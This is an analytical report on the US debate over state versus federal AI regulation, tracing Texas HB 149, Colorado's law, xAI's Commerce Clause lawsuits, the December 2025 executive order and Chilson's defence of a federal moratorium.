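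Supporters of HB 149 describe it as a compromise. Charles Schwertner, its sponsor in the state senate, presented it as guardrails that leave room for innovation, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* cites testimony that unchecked AI can perpetuate bias, compromise privacy and make mistakes that harm consumers. Both versions of the bill overrode city and county rules, so Texas legislators accepted the argument against a patchwork within their own state.

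### Chilson's part in the Texas debate

Chilson wrote very little about the Texas bill. In a March 2025 comment to the White House, he and Smith said that the states considering laws similar to Colorado's included "some led by Republicans." They did not name Texas there, but their footnote cites a January *Houston Chronicle* article, "Could Texas strangle its AI boom before it starts?", by Chris Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute. They submitted the comment the day Capriglione filed his narrower bill, so the example behind their warning was already out of date.

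The best-known letter against the bill went to Texas legislators before Capriglione filed the bill. Neither Chilson nor the Abundance Institute signed the letter. The copy published by Texas Policy Research has 24 signatures, including those of Thierer and the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist. The signatories called the draft a "restrictive, blue-state model" and recommended Utah's lighter law. They share Chilson's general view, but the detailed criticism of the Texas bill came from them and Ball. Chilson does not appear to have commented publicly on the law that Texas enacted.

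### Other states and self-correction

In early 2025, Ball's *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America*, published in Hyperdimensional, listed ten states with bills similar to Colorado's, including Texas. This supports Chilson and Smith's claim that Colorado's approach was spreading, though Chilson seems not to have discussed the Virginia or Connecticut bills by name.

Virginia's HB 2094 would have required developers to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in consequential decisions, and deployers to manage those risks. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. CIO Dive quotes his objection that it would put "onerous burdens" on business owners. Consumer advocates also opposed the bill, but because they considered it too weak. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) describes it as so full of loopholes that it would have protected almost nobody.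 Connecticut's SB 2 failed in 2025, and legislators passed a narrower bill in 2026.

Texas, Virginia and Connecticut each stopped a broad bill, though no federal law required it. Federal politics may still have played a part. The law firm Goodwin (2025) dates the Texas rewrite to the Republican victories of November 2024. But the bill Capriglione filed that December still placed heavy duties on companies, and its fines were higher than in his first draft. The main cuts to the bill came in March 2025, two months before Congress took up the moratorium, so the moratorium proposal can't explain them. By then, critics in Texas had spent months campaigning against the bill.

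Texas's rewrite of its bill is evidence against the claim that only Congress can stop excessive state laws. Reason's *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution* opposes the first version but credits the Texas House with improving it. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* suggests that Democratic-led states might copy the scaled-back bill. People who wanted a stricter law may not consider the rewrite a correction. Scherer, for example, had asked for a tougher law and got a much weaker one.

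Texas and Colorado began with similar texts but revised them differently. Texas bans intentional discrimination, while Colorado requires notices, explanations and human review. These revisions do less to answer Chilson's complaint about the patchwork, because they left the two states' laws further apart than the original texts. The laws don't conflict, however, because a company that follows Colorado's rules in both states and has no intent to discriminate would comply with both states' rules on discrimination.

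## Compliance costs, interstate commerce and the federal remedy

A company that sells hiring software in both Colorado and Texas can obey both states' laws, but it has to pay lawyers to work out how. Chilson argues that state-by-state rules multiply these costs and that small companies suffer most. He and Smith touched on the point briefly in a March 2025 passage on liability, where they wrote that lawsuits would fall hardest on smaller and open-source developers and strengthen large firms that can afford "litigation or compliance costs".

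The full argument appears in a letter to Congress dated 28 January, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Chilson co-signed it with more than 40 others, including Thierer and representatives of the technology trade groups NetChoice and CCIA. They argued that a patchwork makes companies duplicate legal work, which leaves consumers with higher prices and fewer choices, and that start-ups can't absorb the cost, though large firms may.

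Much of the cost of complying with a new law is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $20,000 to check its product against one state's law and adjust its paperwork. Twelve such laws would cost it $240,000, which is 12% of revenue for a start-up that earns $2 million a year and about 0.002% for a company that earns $10 billion.

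This sum holds only if every law requires new compliance work. If one state copies another's law, the extra review costs little. A company can also avoid much of the duplication by following the strictest state's rule everywhere. The signatories object to that too, because a few states would then set "de facto national standards" for people who can't vote there. That objection is fair, but it concerns democratic accountability rather than duplicated costs.

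### What the cost evidence measures

Neither the March comment nor the January letter gives a figure for compliance costs. The European Commission estimate that Chilson and Thierer cited in 2022 covers quality management under a single law, so it can't show how much a second, different law would add to costs.

S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) collects complaints from smaller companies. Kara Lowe, who runs a technology trade group in Kansas City, said these companies were already feeling an economic impact. Her example was Garmin, which has a compliance team for data privacy and AI, but Garmin is a large company and she did not say what the team costs. Morgan Stevens of The App Association, which represents small and medium-sized developers, warned of "mountains of fees" but conceded that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

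None of this evidence measures the cost of conflicting AI laws. To measure it, a researcher would need to compare what similar companies spend under several different state laws with what they would spend under one common law. The researcher would also need to separate the cost of the differences between laws from the cost of regulation itself, because a single strict federal law could cost companies more than several mild state ones.

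State privacy laws have a longer record than state AI laws. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) counts 19 state privacy laws since California passed its own in 2018. It quotes an unnamed executive at a large technology company who expected the company to be legally "defensible" but doubted it could ever be "technically compliant". This is one anecdote, but it suggests that differences between state laws can make compliance difficult even for companies with many lawyers.

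### Do the laws conflict?

Two laws conflict in the strict sense when a company can't obey one without breaking the other. The Colorado and Texas discrimination laws that S&P Global's report compares don't conflict in this sense, and neither do the two states' insurance rules. An insurer can follow both Colorado's rule against models that discriminate and Texas's rule against reviewers letting software decide that a treatment is unnecessary.

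Colorado's 2024 Act could conceivably have created a real conflict with Texas law. To meet its Colorado duty to prevent unequal results, a vendor might have added points to women's scores so that its résumé software passed men and women at equal rates. But Texas bans developing AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and changing scores by sex could break that ban. The vendor could have avoided the conflict by removing whatever criterion caused the gap, such as a preference for unbroken employment, without treating anyone differently by sex. Colorado's replacement law has no duty to prevent unequal results, so the problem has largely disappeared.

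The remaining differences between state laws still cost money, so the cost argument doesn't depend on the laws conflicting. An employer operating in Colorado and Texas could use Colorado's procedure to explain its decisions in both states, but someone has to work out that this satisfies Texas law and keep checking that it still does.

### Congress's power and the dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Companies sell AI products across state lines, so Congress can almost certainly preempt most state AI laws. It doesn't have to prove that those laws conflict or cost too much.

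The *dormant Commerce Clause* applies when Congress has not acted. It is a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's commerce power, and it limits how far a state can interfere with trade between states. A company can use it to challenge a state law on several grounds:

- **Discrimination.** A law that favours local businesses over out-of-state competitors is almost always invalid.
- **Excessive burden.** A law that treats both alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).
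- **Control of other states.** A state generally can't directly regulate a transaction that has no connection to it.

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so the ban affected farms across the country. All nine justices refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with such effects, and the Court ruled 5–4 against the producers. Six justices kept the *Pike* test, while three thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral benefits in a case like this. Companies can still bring claims of excessive burden but will find them hard to win.

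In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) argues that *Ross* fits AI badly. A farmer can separate the pigs meant for California from the rest, but a developer does not train a separate leading model for each state. If California changes how a company trains its model, everyone gets the changed model. The contrast is less sharp than Frazier suggests, because the pork producers in *Ross* also argued that they could not practically separate their supplies, and they lost. The argument also covers only laws that affect training. A developer can often meet a rule about notices, appeals or particular uses by changing what it does for customers in one state.

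### The lawsuits so far

Chilson and Smith had asked the Attorney General to prepare to support a private company's dormant Commerce Clause case. On 9 April 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block Colorado's 2024 Act, giving the Attorney General a possible case to support.

xAI argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the Act directly regulated activity outside Colorado, because it covered AI systems anywhere that affected a Colorado resident. It also argued under *Pike* that the Act's burdens on interstate commerce far outweighed any local benefit.

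xAI has no offices in Colorado, but it sells to businesses there and has many registered users in the state, which weakens its argument about activity elsewhere. Its argument about residents is stronger, because software can often detect where a person is but not where that person lives. However, an employer or a bank usually has the person's address.

The *Pike* claim depends on how much a developer would have to change. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) lists a possible need to retrain models nationwide among the burdens xAI alleged. But xAI also mentioned extra guardrails on responses and cited research on reducing bias through system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A developer could change those for particular customers without retraining the model.

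The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). This was not the support that Chilson and Smith had requested, because the department relied only on the Equal Protection Clause and left the commerce claim to xAI. It argued that the Act pushed companies to discriminate to correct unequal results and exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

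Three days later the court paused the case at the parties' request. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows no ruling on the commerce claim by mid-November 2026. The judge barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the Act, or any replacement passed that session, until two weeks after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file that request. Colorado's new law may therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 with nobody able to enforce it.

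xAI's chances on the commerce claim look poor. The 2024 Act treated Colorado companies and outsiders alike, and *Ross* answers most of the complaint about effects in other states. The new law also lacks the duty of care on which the retraining argument depended. A state law that dictated how developers train their models would be a better target.

xAI has brought two other suits against state AI laws, and neither has yet succeeded:

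- **California.** A judge refused to block a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, and xAI appealed, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* recounts. The state was defending the decision on appeal in July 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.
- **Minnesota.** The company challenged a ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, and Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the Justice Department supported it. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims. The judge denied an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and xAI appealed.

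### Chilson's remedies and the December 2025 order

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, nine months after Chilson and Smith sent their comment. The order's main tools resemble those in the comment.

| | Chilson and Smith, March 2025 | Executive order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money | Agencies say which state AI rules would cost a state its federal funds, including broadband grants | Restricts some broadband grants to states with AI laws that the administration considers onerous |
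| Lawsuits | The Attorney General supports a private commerce case | A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws itself |
| Preemption | Congress overrides restrictive state laws | Officials draft a proposal for Congress |

The resemblance doesn't show that the comment influenced the order. Thierer and others had also asked for federal action, and the federal government often uses grant conditions to pressure states. Chilson and Smith also wanted to give projects in AI-friendly states priority for federal permits and to exempt federal contractors from state AI rules that interfered with their work.

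The order makes the same argument about small firms as the January letter. A Justice Department memo setting up the task force quotes the order's claim that a patchwork makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Under the memo, the task force is also to challenge laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, so the department could still bring the kind of case Chilson wanted.

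To override a state law, the administration needs a court ruling, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised; an executive order isn't enough. EPIC, a privacy group, has fought each federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 on this basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). In July, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported on another federal proposal, which named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination even though the state had already repealed it.

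### Chilson's defence of the moratorium

Congress had come closer to preemption before the order. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

More than 140 organisations opposed the moratorium in Demand Progress' letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They called it a "total immunity provision" and warned that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without answering to lawmakers or the public. Chilson replied that general laws would still apply. Lichfield's *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) quotes him as saying that civil rights and privacy laws were "completely unaffected", and that deliberately designing a harmful algorithm would probably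 break existing law in most states. He added that if the moratorium blocked a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves, a state could rewrite it to cover all similar systems, AI or not.

Chilson also had to defend the moratorium bill's definition of AI, which was as broad as the state definitions he had criticised for leaving businesses unsure whether their tools counted. In the collection edited by Hendrix, he argued that the breadth did no harm in the moratorium. State laws use the definition to put duties on businesses, he said, whereas the moratorium used it only to identify laws that single out AI, which is much easier to check.

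Chilson was right that the definition would not burden businesses, but a broader definition would have taken more power from the states. He accepted this, writing that if Colorado's law regulated spellcheckers as AI, then blocking it was "a good thing".

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union disputed that the moratorium covered only laws that single out AI. A speed limit regulates lorries without singling them out, and in the same way a privacy or negligence law can regulate AI. The bill did exempt some state laws, but Venzke read the exemption as setting three conditions, in paraphrase:

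1. The law removes barriers to AI, or uses AI to streamline procedures such as licensing.
2. It puts no substantive duties on AI, unless it is a general law that treats all technology alike.
3. It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable and applies to all technology alike.

The moratorium joined the conditions for its exemption with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. Negligence law treats all technology alike and charges no fee, but it doesn't exist to remove barriers to AI, so on Venzke's reading it would lose the exemption. He noted that the House had revised other parts of the moratorium but left the "and" in place.

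A court might have rejected that reading, because judges try to avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless. Few general laws promote AI, so the explicit exception for them would have had almost no effect. Chilson was probably right about what the drafters intended. But his defence rested on the protection for general laws, which was unclear, even though he had called the moratorium "far less vague than the laws it would limit".

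The bill exempted general laws that treated AI like other systems with "comparable functions", but Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports argued that some things AI does have no equivalent in other systems, such as facial recognition, realistic deepfakes and the automated screening of thousands of job applicants. Courts might have taken years to decide how the exemption applied to those uses.

Chilson's advice to write laws that cover all technology solves part of this. A state can ban fake sexual images however people make them. A neutral rule on safety tests for the most capable AI models is harder to write, because no ordinary software resembles them. The advice is also hard to reconcile with his complaint about Colorado, because a law on every tool that employers use for hiring would cover the simple spreadsheets he wanted states to leave alone.

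Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *Wired*, agreed with Chilson about rules for developers and would have accepted a moratorium limited to those rules. But most state AI laws restrict how people use AI, and Lichfield compared them to speed limits, which make driving safer without telling car makers what to build. He wanted states to try different rules so that Congress could learn from the results. Frazier doubts that states will run real experiments, because they rarely collect data or give their laws an expiry date. Even so, Frazier would let states regulate the use of AI in hiring, schools and health care.

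Chilson's own principles fit this division fairly well. He and Smith had asked for a "use-based approach," arguing that AI models pose no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies them to a purpose. That is a reason to stop states from regulating the models, but not to stop them from regulating the uses.

### From the Senate vote to the 2026 elections

Governor Polis, who had signed Colorado's Act, supported the moratorium. AEI quotes his office as saying that a patchwork "would leave consumers worse off overall". He wanted Congress to suspend state AI laws for several years while it wrote strong national consumer protections, which would regulate AI more heavily than Chilson's "light touch".

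On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it.

By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In the January 2026 letter, Chilson and the other signatories asked Congress to preempt "certain" state laws for a limited period while it wrote a national framework. This was a more modest request than the ten-year moratorium he had defended.

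In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's objection that this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Because the draft targets state laws on model development, it would probably leave most of Colorado's new law in force, since the law's main duties fall on businesses that use AI.

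Congress had not preempted state AI laws when Democrats won both houses in November 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to survive the elections but thinks the new Congress could eventually pass a federal standard. That might give Chilson the single national policy he has asked for, but a Democratic Congress is unlikely to write one as light as he wants, and Trump would have to sign it.
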